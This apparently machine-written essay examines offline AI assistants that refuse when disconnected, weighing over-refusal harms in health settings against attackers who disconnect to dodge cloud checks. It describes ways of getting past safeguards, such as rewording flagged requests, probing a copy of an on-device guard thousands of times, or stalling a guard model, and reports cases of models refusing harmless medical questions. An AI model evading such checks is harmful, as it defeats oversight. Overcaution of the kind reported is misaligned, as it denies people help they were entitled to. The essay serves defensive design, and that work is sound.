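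Some computers, such as those that control factories and power plants, are always offline, and AV-Comparatives holds their security software to a stricter standard. To pass the *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (AV-Comparatives, 2026), a product had to block five kinds of attack on a machine with no connection and still allow a legitimate update from a USB stick. Products that need the cloud to decide what to trust weren't eligible. Two products passed, which shows that security software can block strictly offline without disrupting normal operation, at least in the configurations tested. But a factory computer runs a fairly stable set of programs, so its security software can block anything it doesn't already trust. An assistant that refused every unfamiliar question would be almost useless, because people ask it new questions every day.

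## Refusing until the connection returns

An assistant that fails closed can refuse every request while it is offline, refuse only the requests its trigger flags, or hold flagged requests and send them to the cloud later. Under any of these policies, a user who disconnects on purpose gains less than if the assistant failed open. But honest users are also left without an answer, sometimes when they have nobody else to ask. The evidence on how this affects them comes from tests of offline health assistants, a deployment in Kenyan hospitals, and studies of how people react when a connected chatbot refuses. None of it concerns a hybrid assistant that refused because it had lost its connection.

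### What an attacker still gains

Refusing every request while offline, as Firebase's "only in-cloud" mode does, prevents an attacker from getting anything from the assistant. It works even if the trigger is so poor that refusing only the requests it flags would barely help. But the refusal applies to only one app. Apple and Google let other apps use the phone's built-in model, so the user may be able to reach the same model through one of those.

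If the assistant refuses only flagged requests while offline, users gain nothing by disconnecting. Flagged requests get no reply, and requests the trigger misses would have stayed on the device even with a connection.

Disconnecting lets an attacker practise rewording a request without a server detecting the attempts. Each refusal shows that that wording set off the trigger. The device could record the attempts and report them later, but someone who controls the device could erase the record.

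A user who has avoided the cloud checks may not need much skill to get past the on-device model too. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested a small medical model with the kind of rewording and insistence a worried patient might try. Honest users also reword refused questions, so a second attempt doesn't prove bad intent.

If the assistant holds a flagged request until the connection returns, an attacker gets no immediate reply, and the request later reaches the cloud's safety checks unless the attacker deletes it first. *Offline LLM*, a design page for a disaster-response app, describes one way to hold requests. While the phone is offline, its on-device model gives guidance immediately, and the app stores each unsent action with a timestamp. When the connection returns, the app sends the stored actions to the server in order and marks each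 one as synced only after the server confirms it. The server, not the phone, decides whether to send help.

That app gives guidance while it holds the request, but an assistant that only held flagged requests would leave the user waiting. Waiting is acceptable for a question about changing a dose next week, but not for one about pills the user has already swallowed. If an urgent question reaches the server six hours late, it needs a timestamp so that the cloud model can first check whether the user is all right. The app should also get the user's permission before sending anything, because some people disconnect to keep a question off a server.

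### When nothing else can answer

In some hospitals, an assistant that refused everything offline would be unavailable for much of the working day. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a newborn-care assistant used in public hospitals in rural Kenya. Staff used it for 532 newborns over ten months of ordinary hospital work, and 35% of their sessions took place entirely offline. The assistant uses a version of GPT-4, which normally runs on a server, and its offline design mainly stores records on the tablet and syncs them later, so staff may have had no new advice from the model during those sessions. The study doesn't show what patients lost as a result.

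Developers who build for such places tend to treat an unnecessary refusal as a fault. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, Maurice and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 2.2 billion people worldwide were still offline in 2025, and describes an assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria that runs entirely on an Android phone. The assistant must explain routine matters instead of giving a generic referral, and send emergencies straight to in-person care. Clinicians judged 147 of its 150 test answers acceptable. About a third of the questions described possible warning signs or emergencies, which a safety trigger would probably flag. The result may be somewhat inflated, because the organisation that built the assistant had its own doctors write and review the questions.

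First aid is a harder test because a wrong instruction can injure someone within minutes. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to give first-aid advice in places without a phone signal. Four large language models scored its answers to 41 questions on a scale of 0 to 5, using reference answers that a medical professional had checked. An answer that only told the user to call emergency services could score at most 2, because the user may be unable to call anyone. One version of the system replaced answers it judged unsafe with a fixed message about keeping the patient still and watching their breathing. That message could also score at most 2.

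The best version's ratings averaged only 2.51. About 58% were 3 or 4, for advice that was partly or mostly complete, and 13% were 0 or 1, for advice that was wrong or dangerous. Before the extra training, 65% of the model's ratings were 0 or 1. Salvi and colleagues describe one question about an arm wound that was still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. The correct next step was a tourniquet, but a trained version of the model recommended another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure.

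On this scale, the best version's answers were usually better than a refusal, which would presumably score 0, as an empty answer does. But the scale gives nearly the same score to an empty answer and a harmful instruction. The difference matters to the patient, because someone who trusts a wrong answer may be less likely to do something sensible than someone who gets no answer. For the untrained model, refusing might well have been safer than answering.

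In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) measured the trade-off more directly, using a prototype offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. At first, the assistant often told the nurse to refer the patient to a doctor without saying what to do in the meantime, which Ren calls deflection. Ren then rewrote the model's instructions to require practical steps before any referral, and tested both versions on 312 written cases from Kenya. The table also includes another model of the same size. A separate language model graded all the answers.

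| Model and instructions | Deflected | Potentially harmful | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, original | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, rewritten | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, original | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, rewritten | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |

With Gemma 4, the new instructions prevented about 92 deflections and added about nine potentially harmful answers, or roughly one for every ten deflections prevented. The answers also contained twice as many of the key facts that experts expected. A second model classified the one dangerous rating as a false alarm. This trade-off looks good for a nurse, who is trained to catch some of the errors, but a frightened parent would catch fewer.

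Gemma 3n rarely deflected and gave far more harmful advice. Most of the dangerous answers that the second model confirmed involved doses wrong by a factor of about ten, unsuitable drugs or unsafe treatment. A developer has to test the particular model that would answer medical questions offline before deciding whether to refuse them.

None of these studies followed patients to see whether they did worse when the assistant gave no answer. How much users lose when the assistant refuses also depends on what else is available. A field app for newborn care in Guatemala, described in *Integrating Indigenous Maya practices and digital health tools to improve outcomes*, guides its users offline with preset medical rules and no language model. Users who already have a tool like that on their phone lose much less when the assistant refuses.

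A refusal can itself harm someone in emotional distress. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety measures, such as scripted warnings and referrals to professionals, had disrupted conversations they valued. One 18-year-old compared this to losing the "last chance to talk to people". These users were online and could look for help elsewhere, but someone who gets the same refusal offline may have no other way to reach anyone.

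### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Medical questions often contain alarming words. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, includes harmless questions about killing cancer cells, using opioids in palliative care and defining the lethal dose of morphine. A trigger that looked only for words such as "kill" and "overdose" would flag all of them. In the earlier example, a trigger that wrongly flagged just 2% of harmless requests produced more mistaken refusals than correct ones.

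A classifier that considers the whole sentence should do better, but even large models refuse some harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. The models refused 11.9% of them on average, although 44 models refused fewer than 10%. Models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at refusing harmful ones, so a developer may be able to reduce over-refusal without letting more harmful requests through.

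Refusals of ordinary health questions are much rarer but unevenly spread. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, and only two models refused any. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused none of 400 medical questions in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The three newer models in that test refused almost nothing in any language. If on-device triggers also caused more refusals in languages like Swahili and Zulu, some of the extra refusals would affect people in places with less reliable connections.

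All of those models ran on servers, but *Foundation Models*, a report on Apple's developer forum, concerns the model built into the phone. The developer of a health app reports using it to write short summaries of users' own glucose readings and menstrual cycles. The app gave no medical advice and had worked reliably for months. After an update to a test version of iOS 27, the model refused every prompt in two separately built features. The developer hadn't changed the code, and Apple's more permissive filter setting made no difference because the model itself was refusing. The prompts contained terms such as "progesterone" and "diabetes". A second developer reported that the model had also begun to refuse legitimate prompts frequently in a journaling app.

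This case shows that a model update can make an app refuse harmless requests even when its developer has changed nothing. It did not involve an outage, and two developers' experience with test software can't show how common the problem is. A hybrid app could send the refused prompt to a cloud model while online, but without a connection the user would get no answer and the phone couldn't download a fix. Developers should therefore repeat their tests with harmless requests after every model update, with the network off.

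Repeated refusals may also push people towards other products. Survival LLM, a free chatbot for home computers, works offline and draws on a stored library of medical and emergency guides. Hackaday's *An AI Chatbot For The Apocalypse* (2026) reports that the model Survival LLM installs on computers with less than 32 gigabytes of memory answered 14 of 22 test questions correctly, while a model that needs at least 128 gigabytes answered 21. Tom's Guide's *I found a free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi* says that these figures come from the developer's own tests and that the chatbot shows users the passages behind its answers.

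Someone whose usual assistant refused to help during one storm might install this chatbot before the next, since it can't be downloaded during a power cut. They would then keep using an assistant that gets eight in 22 emergency questions wrong and is outside the original provider's safeguards. How many people would switch is unknown.

### Someone else can cause the refusal

If an assistant refuses whenever it can't reach its server, anyone who can block the connection can stop it from answering. That might be a controlling partner who manages the home Wi-Fi or a government that shuts down mobile data during a protest. Security engineers call this denial of service. If the product instead keeps answering offline, which is called failing open, the same person can only force the user onto the weaker on-device model.

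Experiments on connected systems have produced similar results by interfering with the safety check itself. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that an attacker could use a safeguard's false alarms to block legitimate requests. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues used an attack to stall the guard model of a web-shopping agent. A rule that blocked unchecked actions then stopped 34 of 55 actions, while a rule that allowed them let a payment through without review.

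If the assistant refuses only flagged requests while offline, an outsider who cuts the connection can block fewer requests, but those may be the ones the outsider most wants to stop. A question about an injury or about leaving a violent relationship is more likely to be flagged than a request for a recipe, and a controlling partner can prevent an answer without touching the victim's phone.

The harm an outsider can do by interfering depends on the type of request. Blocking instructions for making a weapon harms no honest user and gains the outsider nothing worth having, but blocking advice about an overdose may lead to a death. This is another reason to build a trigger that reports the type of risk.

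Holding a request helps if the block covers only one network, because the phone can send the request once it connects to another. It doesn't help someone who needs an answer now. A phone without data may still be able to make a call, so the assistant should mention this when it refuses an urgent request.

### What to tell the user

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and refusals in response to general questions. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A company that chose its offline policy by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to let the on-device model guess.

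Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. Average satisfaction with a rare refusal rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system gave a reason, compared with 3.38 for replies from a system that never refused. When refusals were frequent, the explanation made no clear difference. If a crude trigger makes an assistant refuse often, better wording is unlikely to satisfy its users. The reasons given in this experiment were that information was missing or conflicting. A lost connection might have a different effect, particularly because the user can sometimes fix it.

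The wording also affects whether the user feels accused. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that language models typically refuse by criticising the request or steering the user towards something else, and seldom blame their own limits. An offline assistant can truthfully say that it needs a connection to check this kind of question, which blames nobody. The developer should write that message in advance rather than leave it to the on-device model. Giving no reason is worse. The review *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that some chatbots ended high-risk conversations abruptly and without explanation, leaving users feeling abandoned or disoriented.

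Explaining that the connection is down helps honest users and gives an attacker no new information, because anyone who disconnected on purpose already knows that the server is out of reach. A traveller who forgot that airplane mode was on can turn it off. If the phone's other apps can still connect, the message may be the user's first sign that someone is blocking the assistant's server.

More specific explanations are riskier. Naming a broad category, such as medicines, can help a sincere user ask a clearer question, but it also helps an attacker a little by showing how the trigger classified the request. Showing the risk score or the words that raised the flag would help an attacker much more, because they could use that information to decide how to reword the request. Honest users have little need for either. Withholding these details offers only limited protection, since a skilled attacker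 can study the trigger on the phone, but it does slow down less skilled attackers.

The message also shouldn't promise that reconnecting will bring an answer. The cloud model may refuse the same question, and someone about to walk an hour to find a signal should know that before setting out. A better message would say that the assistant can check the question once it is online, and that anyone in immediate danger should try to call for help or find another person now.

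## Moving the safety check onto the device

An assistant that refuses flagged requests offline does so because the check that might clear them runs on a server. The developer could instead put a guard model on the phone, so that flagged requests still get a second check without a connection. Most of the evidence on how well this would work comes from tests of guard models on servers. One team ran its guard on phones and another ran part of its system on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, but neither tested a hybrid assistant that switches to a local guard when it loses its connection. The closest older technology is the web browser, whose makers spent years moving a security check from a server onto the device.

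### How a guard model reaches a decision

A guard model takes a prompt, or a prompt together with the reply, and estimates the probability that it is harmful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, set out the usual method. The guard is a language model trained to output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". It first gives each word a raw score, *z*, and a formula turns the two scores into a probability:

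*p* = e^*z*(unsafe) / (e^*z*(safe) + e^*z*(unsafe))

If "safe" scores 1 and "unsafe" scores 2, *p* is 7.39 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.73. The guard flags the request if *p* is above a threshold the developer chooses. It would flag this request at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but causes more false alarms.

Researchers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the guard flags).

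F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a guard flags 90 requests, 70 of them harmful. Its precision is 78%, its recall is 70% and its F1 is 0.74. If the same guard screens 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its error rates stay the same, it still catches 70 but wrongly flags 220, so its precision drops to 24% and its F1 to 0.36. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than a phone would receive, so a guard with a high F1 in testing may still raise mostly false alarms in daily use.

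The best threshold also depends on whose definition of harm applies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models from Alibaba's Qwen team that can label a request "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Controversial requests count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On one set of test prompts, the smallest model scored 0.908 in strict mode and 0.769 in loose mode. On another, it scored 0.651 in strict mode and 0.777 in loose mode. The better mode differed because the people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as unsafe.

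A developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, as the company Astroware did for the guards in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Offline, that would let an assistant flag possible weapons requests more readily than questions about medicines. This only works if the guard can tell the categories apart, which is harder than detecting harm in general. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) compared several guards on seven categories of harm. The best, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of only 0.517 across the categories. Training a new guard to detect self-harm is particularly difficult because public datasets contain few examples of it.

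### Small guards compared with large ones

A phone has room for only a small guard, which can be less accurate than a large one. Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3 on a widely used set of prompts and replies. The version with 1 billion parameters scored an F1 of 0.670, and the version with 8 billion scored 0.705. When a user asked how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, the small guard wrongly classed the exchange as harmful, but the large one did not.

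The small guard was often right where the large one was wrong, so an ideal combination of the two would score much higher than the large guard alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that a combination using the large guard only where it was right and the small one was wrong would score 0.810 and need the large guard for just 5% of cases.

Lee and colleagues trained a router to predict those cases from the small guard's internal activity. The router's F1 at this task averaged about 0.50 over six datasets, compared with 0.35 for a rule based on the small guard's uncertainty. An offline phone can't use a large guard, but it could still use such a router to identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong and treat those requests more cautiously.

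Guards released since then have narrowed the gap in English. The table gives the F1 scores that developers report for guards of different sizes, including those in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). Each row comes from a different test, so scores are only comparable within a row.

| Guard | Test material | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | English prompts and replies | 0.670 (1 billion parameters) | 0.705 (8 billion) |
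| Qwen3Guard | English prompts | 0.881 (0.6 billion) | 0.900 (8 billion) |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | English prompts | 0.909 (0.8 billion) | 0.921 (4 billion) |
| Qwen3Guard | Prompts in many languages | 0.748 (0.6 billion) | 0.850 (8 billion) |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Text in many languages | 0.836 (0.6 billion) | 0.884 (8 billion) |

The English scores for Qwen3Guard overstate how well it would do in a product, because the Qwen team used whichever mode did better on each dataset. Developers have to choose one mode before they know what users will ask. The smallest model averages 0.847 when it runs in strict mode on every dataset.

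Other studies also find that size matters little in some settings. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters had no significant advantage over one with 300 million on two datasets. *UniGuard* (2026) reports only marginal gains from replacing a guard of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 4 or 8 billion. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), by contrast, reports that larger guards did clearly better, especially at resisting manipulation and working across languages. The language finding fits the table, where the gap between small and large versions is widest for multilingual material. The manipulation finding matters more for deliberate disconnection, since someone who disconnects on purpose may also disguise the request.

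A very small guard can nearly match a large one on average and still have a serious weakness. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that analyses the whole text at once instead of writing out a verdict word by word. The guard scored 0.877 on English prompts, close to the 0.894 scored by the best larger guard, which had 7 billion parameters. But on a set of replies designed to expose false alarms, it scored 0.743, while an 8-billion-parameter guard scored 0.921. The paper lists the small guard's sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems still to be fixed.

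False alarms can be much more common in languages other than English. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts in English, but 68.5% in Indian languages such as Hindi and Bengali, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. The larger version was only a little better, at 60.7% and 52.6%. If an offline assistant refused everything either version flagged, it would be of little use to speakers of these languages, because at these rates it would refuse more than half of their safe prompts.

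### What a second check would change

A developer could use a local guard to screen every request or to recheck only those that the escalation trigger flags. The following table extends the earlier example of 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless requests, in which the trigger catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The on-device model gives a harmful reply to 76% of the harmful requests it answers. For the guard, the table uses the error rates reported for the smaller HaloGuard in English, which missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe ones.

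| Offline policy | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 760 | 0 |
| Refuse whatever the trigger flags | 152 | 1,980 |
| Recheck flagged requests, and refuse those the guard also flags | 210 | 85 |
| Ignore the trigger, and refuse whatever the guard flags | 72 | 4,257 |

By this calculation, rechecking avoids 1,895 mistaken refusals but allows 58 more harmful replies. The calculation assumes that the trigger and the guard make their mistakes independently, which is too optimistic. A harmless question that set off the trigger probably contains alarming words, and those words may set off the guard too. If the guard wrongly flagged half of these questions, the assistant would still refuse 990 of them, half as many as without the guard but far more than the 85 expected if the mistakes were independent.

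The last row has the fewest harmful replies but more than twice as many mistaken refusals as simply refusing whatever the trigger flags. A guard that wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts is too error-prone to screen all of a phone's traffic if every flag leads to a refusal.

### Memory, delay and tests on real devices

Memory limits the choice of guard more than delay does. At 4 bits per parameter, a guard with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, well over twice as much as the 3-billion-parameter model it would protect. A guard with 1 billion parameters takes up about half a gigabyte. *OpenGuardrails* reports that compression cut a 14-billion-parameter guard's memory use to less than a quarter while keeping over 98% of its accuracy.

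Da Cruz Filho and colleagues cite earlier work showing that guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters can take seconds per request on an ordinary processor. They trained much smaller models to reproduce Llama Guard 3's classifications of about 97,000 prompts. One of these classified a request in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The small models matched the large guard on adversarial text, within the margin of error, but did worse on plainly worded prompts. They were not trained to detect jailbreaks, so a product using one of these models would need a separate defence against jailbreaks.

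*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested a guard on actual phones. The guard has only 15 million parameters, which take up about 30 megabytes at 16 bits each. It sits between the chat app and the on-device model and blocks any prompt it decides the model shouldn't answer. The guard doesn't depend on how the model works, so a developer can combine it with any model without retraining either.

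Nakka and colleagues tested seven small models on 170 harmful prompts, each asked directly and in two jailbroken forms. Without the guard, three of the models gave unsafe replies to more than 80% of the direct prompts. Adding the guard cut unsafe replies by at least 87% on average. Each check took an average of about 135 milliseconds across three phones, including the ageing Samsung S21. That delay is small next to the 8 to 55 seconds Koul's phone took to answer a short or medium question.

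The guard's accuracy is less certain than its speed. Nakka and colleagues report that it classified 94% of the prompts correctly, but all of those prompts were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The only evidence on false alarms comes from held-out examples in the dataset they built to train the guard, where it misclassified 1.6% of one class and 2.9% of the other. Real users' harmless questions are more varied than those examples, and the study doesn't show how many of them the guard would block.

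Another approach compares each prompt with a store of known examples. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MOMAT*, designed such a system for compressed models. It works in four steps:

1. A separate model with 0.3 billion parameters turns the prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The system searches collections of harmful and harmless examples, which Li and colleagues call atlases, for the entries closest in meaning to the prompt.
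3. A small classifier uses the prompt's numbers and the similarity scores to estimate the probability of harm.
4. If the probability reaches the threshold, the system finds a safe response template and bases its reply on that. Otherwise the language model answers as usual.

Li and colleagues tested MOMAT on compressed copies of two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Without it, the attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts were 32.5% and 28% for Llama, and 68.2% and 67.5% for Mistral. MOMAT reduced all four rates to zero. It did not change the share of harmless prompts that the models refused, which ranged from 12.7% to 17%, even though those prompts were on the same topics as the harmful ones.

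This perfect result probably reflects the test as much as the defence. Three existing defences also cut Llama's attack success rate to zero on the same prompts. The test covered the same categories of harm as the stored examples, and Bhatti and Vaddina found that a classifier can do much worse on unfamiliar categories. Li and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about MOMAT and rewrote prompts to get past it.

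MOMAT also needs a lot of memory for a phone. The version timed on the Raspberry Pi searched 162,084 examples, which take up about 660 megabytes at full precision. That is more than a compressed guard with 1 billion parameters needs, and it doesn't include the model that encodes the prompt. The search took about 150 milliseconds per prompt. Li and colleagues also simulated a special chip that searches inside its memory and calculated that it would be more than four million times as fast, though a person typing one question at a time would hardly notice the difference.

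### What a local guard cannot replace

A guard on the phone lacks the account history that a server may hold. *SAFESHIELD*, for example, handles every request independently. A phone could keep its own record of warning signs, but the record would miss conversations on the user's other devices, and the user could delete it. A provider can also compare accounts and may notice that 50 of them have sent the same unusual prompt, which a guard on a single phone can't detect.

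A local guard also goes out of date. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't keep learning after its release, so it may misjudge new kinds of prompts. Developers can make updates small by keeping some of the rules outside the model. *SAFESHIELD* stores its patterns and thresholds in a configuration file, and a phone could download a new file in a second. But the phone has to connect to get it, and someone who wants to keep using an old weakness has a good reason to stay offline.

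The greatest loss is secrecy. An attacker who sends requests to a server sees only its answers, but one with a copy of the guard can examine how it works and test it without anyone knowing. At 135 milliseconds per check, a program could try more than 26,000 wordings in an hour. Any wording that got past the guard would also get past it on every other phone with the same version, so thousands of unskilled people could use what one skilled person found.

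Putting a guard on the device might also weaken the one in the cloud. Small guards are often trained to imitate large ones, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues' models were, and a good imitation may share the original's weaknesses. If a company shipped a small copy of its own cloud guard, attackers could practise on the copy before trying the server. Training the local guard on different data would reduce this risk and also make the two guards less likely to miss the same requests.

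Someone who controls the device's software can remove the guard. Most people can't do that on a locked-down phone, but if the guard belongs to one app, they may be able to reach the same built-in model through another app. A phone maker can prevent this by building the guard into the operating system's interface to the model, so that every app's requests pass through the guard.

Finally, a guard doesn't give the small model the stronger model's knowledge. If the guard classes the question about alcohol and sleeping pills as harmless, the small model still has to answer it, and most guards check for forbidden content rather than wrong doses.

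### How web browsers stopped depending on a server

Browser makers faced the same choice between failing open and failing closed. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, which confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke the certificate early, but this protects only users whose browsers receive notice of the revocation.

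Certificate authorities originally published lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download. By 2015, the list covering a typical certificate was about 51 kilobytes, but the largest was 76 megabytes, far too much to download before opening a page. A later system, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), lets the browser check a single certificate with the authority's server, and the response is usually under a kilobyte. However, the request delays the page, reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting, and works only if the server replies.

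Browsers therefore needed a rule for when the revocation server didn't reply. Most failed open, meaning they loaded the page anyway. That made the check nearly worthless against a deliberate attack, because a thief who can impersonate a website to a victim usually controls part of the victim's connection and can also block the request to the revocation server. An assistant that answers everything when it is offline has the same weakness.

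Researchers found in 2018 that 1.7% of requests to revocation servers failed at the network level and about 2% more returned an unusable answer. A browser that failed closed, insisting on a valid reply, would have refused to connect after roughly one check in 27, nearly always to a legitimate site. Anyone who took down an authority's server would also have blocked access to every website that depended on it. Browser makers chose availability, and many gave up on the check almost entirely. By 2015, Chrome actively checked only one special class of certificate, and no mobile browser checked any.

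The need for revocation had become obvious the year before, in 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose websites' keys. Authorities revoked so many certificates that the revoked share rose from about 1% to 11%. Because the system relied on fetching revocation information at the last moment, it was under the most strain when people most needed it. The internet company Cloudflare estimated that distributing one authority's enlarged list could have cost $400,000 in bandwidth.

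In one improvement, called stapling, the website regularly fetches a signed, dated statement that its certificate is still valid and sends it to the browser along with the certificate. The browser then doesn't have to contact anyone else. But a thief with a stolen certificate can leave the statement out, and a browser that fails open will accept the certificate without it. Authorities can mark a certificate so that browsers must require the statement, but in 2018 Firefox was the only browser that enforced the mark.

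Another approach was to send revocation data to browsers in advance. Google gave Chrome a short list of important revocations, called CRLSets, which the browser stores on the device. An attacker can't defeat this check by blocking a request, because the browser doesn't request revocation data when it opens a page. But in 2025 the list required about 600 kilobytes of downloads a day and included only about 1% of all revocations.

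CRLite, which researchers proposed in 2017, fits nearly all revoked certificates into a small file. It uses filters, compact summaries of a list that never miss an item on the list but sometimes match an item that isn't on it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 certificates are revoked. A filter built from those 10 might also match 20 valid ones. Public logs record almost every certificate, so the filter's builders can test all 1,000, find the 20 errors, and put them into a second filter that corrects the first. If the second filter wrongly matches a revoked certificate, a third corrects that, and so on until no errors remain.

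Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, improved the design and turned it on for all desktop users in 2025. In measurements from 2024, the first download was 7 megabytes and covered 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. Updates came every six hours and averaged under 100 kilobytes. In August 2025 Firefox stopped sending OCSP requests for the standard type of certificate, so authorities no longer learned from those requests which sites people visited. The average time to set up a secure connection fell from 172 to 143 milliseconds. With the data already on the device, a browser can fail closed without making websites depend on a revocation server.

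Authorities can also issue certificates that last only hours or days. A stolen certificate soon expires, so nobody needs to revoke it, but websites must renew theirs automatically and often. An offline allowance applies the same idea to an assistant, whose permission expires unless the device reconnects.

These solutions transfer only partly to AI assistants. At any moment, an authority either has revoked a certificate or has not, and the number of certificates is finite, so CRLite's builders can test every certificate in the logs and remove every error. But nobody can list every harmless question a person might ask an assistant, so nobody can find and correct all of a guard's false alarms in advance.

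People also disagree about which requests are harmful. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard's verdict differed from a benchmark's label, and concluded that the label was wrong in 731 of them. Astroware was judging its own product by its own rules, so the true number may be lower. No authority can settle such cases the way a certificate authority settles whether a certificate is valid.

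A request is also easier to alter than a certificate. If a thief changes anything in a certificate, the signature no longer matches and the browser rejects it. But a user can reword a blocked request so that it no longer matches an exact list, while keeping its meaning. MOMAT's search by meaning is meant to catch such rewordings, though it lacks the certainty of an exact list.

Browser users, like antivirus users, have no reason to block updates, but someone who disconnects a phone to get around a safety check does. Sending data in advance therefore works best for users who lose their signal by accident. If a phone's guard received updates every six hours, as Firefox's revocation data does, and the phone last connected within the past day, the guard would be at most about 30 hours out of date.

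## Giving reduced answers and limiting time offline

An assistant that has lost its cloud connection can still give part of an answer. A developer can also set an offline allowance, which limits how many flagged requests the assistant handles, or for how long, before the device must reconnect. The evidence on reduced answers comes from tests of connected models and surveys about AI warnings. Offline allowances come from payment cards, an older technology. The card rules are public, but their effect on fraud is hard to establish.

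### Forms of reduced answer

An assistant can reduce an answer by giving general information and leaving out the operational detail. Someone who asks how to get past a burglar alarm might learn what kinds of sensors it uses, but not how to defeat them. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 along these lines by rewarding help, including indirect help, and penalising unsafe replies in proportion to their severity. On requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3, and its remaining failures were less severe.

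Leaving out detail doesn't always make an answer safe, because an overview can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 115 tasks, each in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. On the ambiguous versions, an automatic grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the answers that did what the user asked and 19% of those that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The models chose which kind of answer to give and may have kept to generalities on the riskiest prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that vagueness adds danger.

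These rates matter a lot in the earlier worked example, where the trigger catches 80% of harmful requests and the local model gives harmful replies to 76% of the rest. If the model gave high-level answers to flagged requests and 58% of those answers were harmful, the overall rate would be about 62%. If it redirected them to a safer task, the rate would be about 30%. If it replied with fixed text that contains nothing harmful, the rate would be 15.2%, the same as if it refused. The first two figures are only illustrative, because they apply results for ambiguous prompts to harmful ones, and most of the models were too large for a phone.

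A small model is a poor choice for improvising a reduced answer. Uppaal and colleagues scored each reply to an ambiguous request from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, with 0 for anything unsafe. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model they tested, averaged 0.27, compared with 0.48 across all 20 models. The researchers also asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the prompts that had drawn unsafe replies. Models often correctly identified a limited answer or a refusal as appropriate, although they had not given one. A developer can avoid this failure by letting the software choose only the category of response and having specialists write the text in advance.

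Prewritten text is the same on every phone, and rewording a question can't get anything from it that it doesn't contain. But the text fits unusual cases badly, and the wrong text can mislead someone. The fixed message in *HandsOnAid* about keeping the patient still doesn't help with a wound that won't stop bleeding. An assistant therefore needs a set of texts, and perhaps one or two questions to choose between them.

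The assistant can cover more topics by searching a medical guide or a collection of medicine leaflets stored on the device and showing the relevant passage, preferably word for word. *RADE* warns that an outdated document or a badly matched passage can make a wrong answer look better supported, because the answer has a citation. The assistant should show the passage's source and age so that the user can see if it concerns a different medicine or is three years old.

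The last option is to let the on-device model write a short reply and mark it as unchecked. This is the easiest to build, and it depends most on how people respond to warnings.

### Why a warning label doesn't stop misuse

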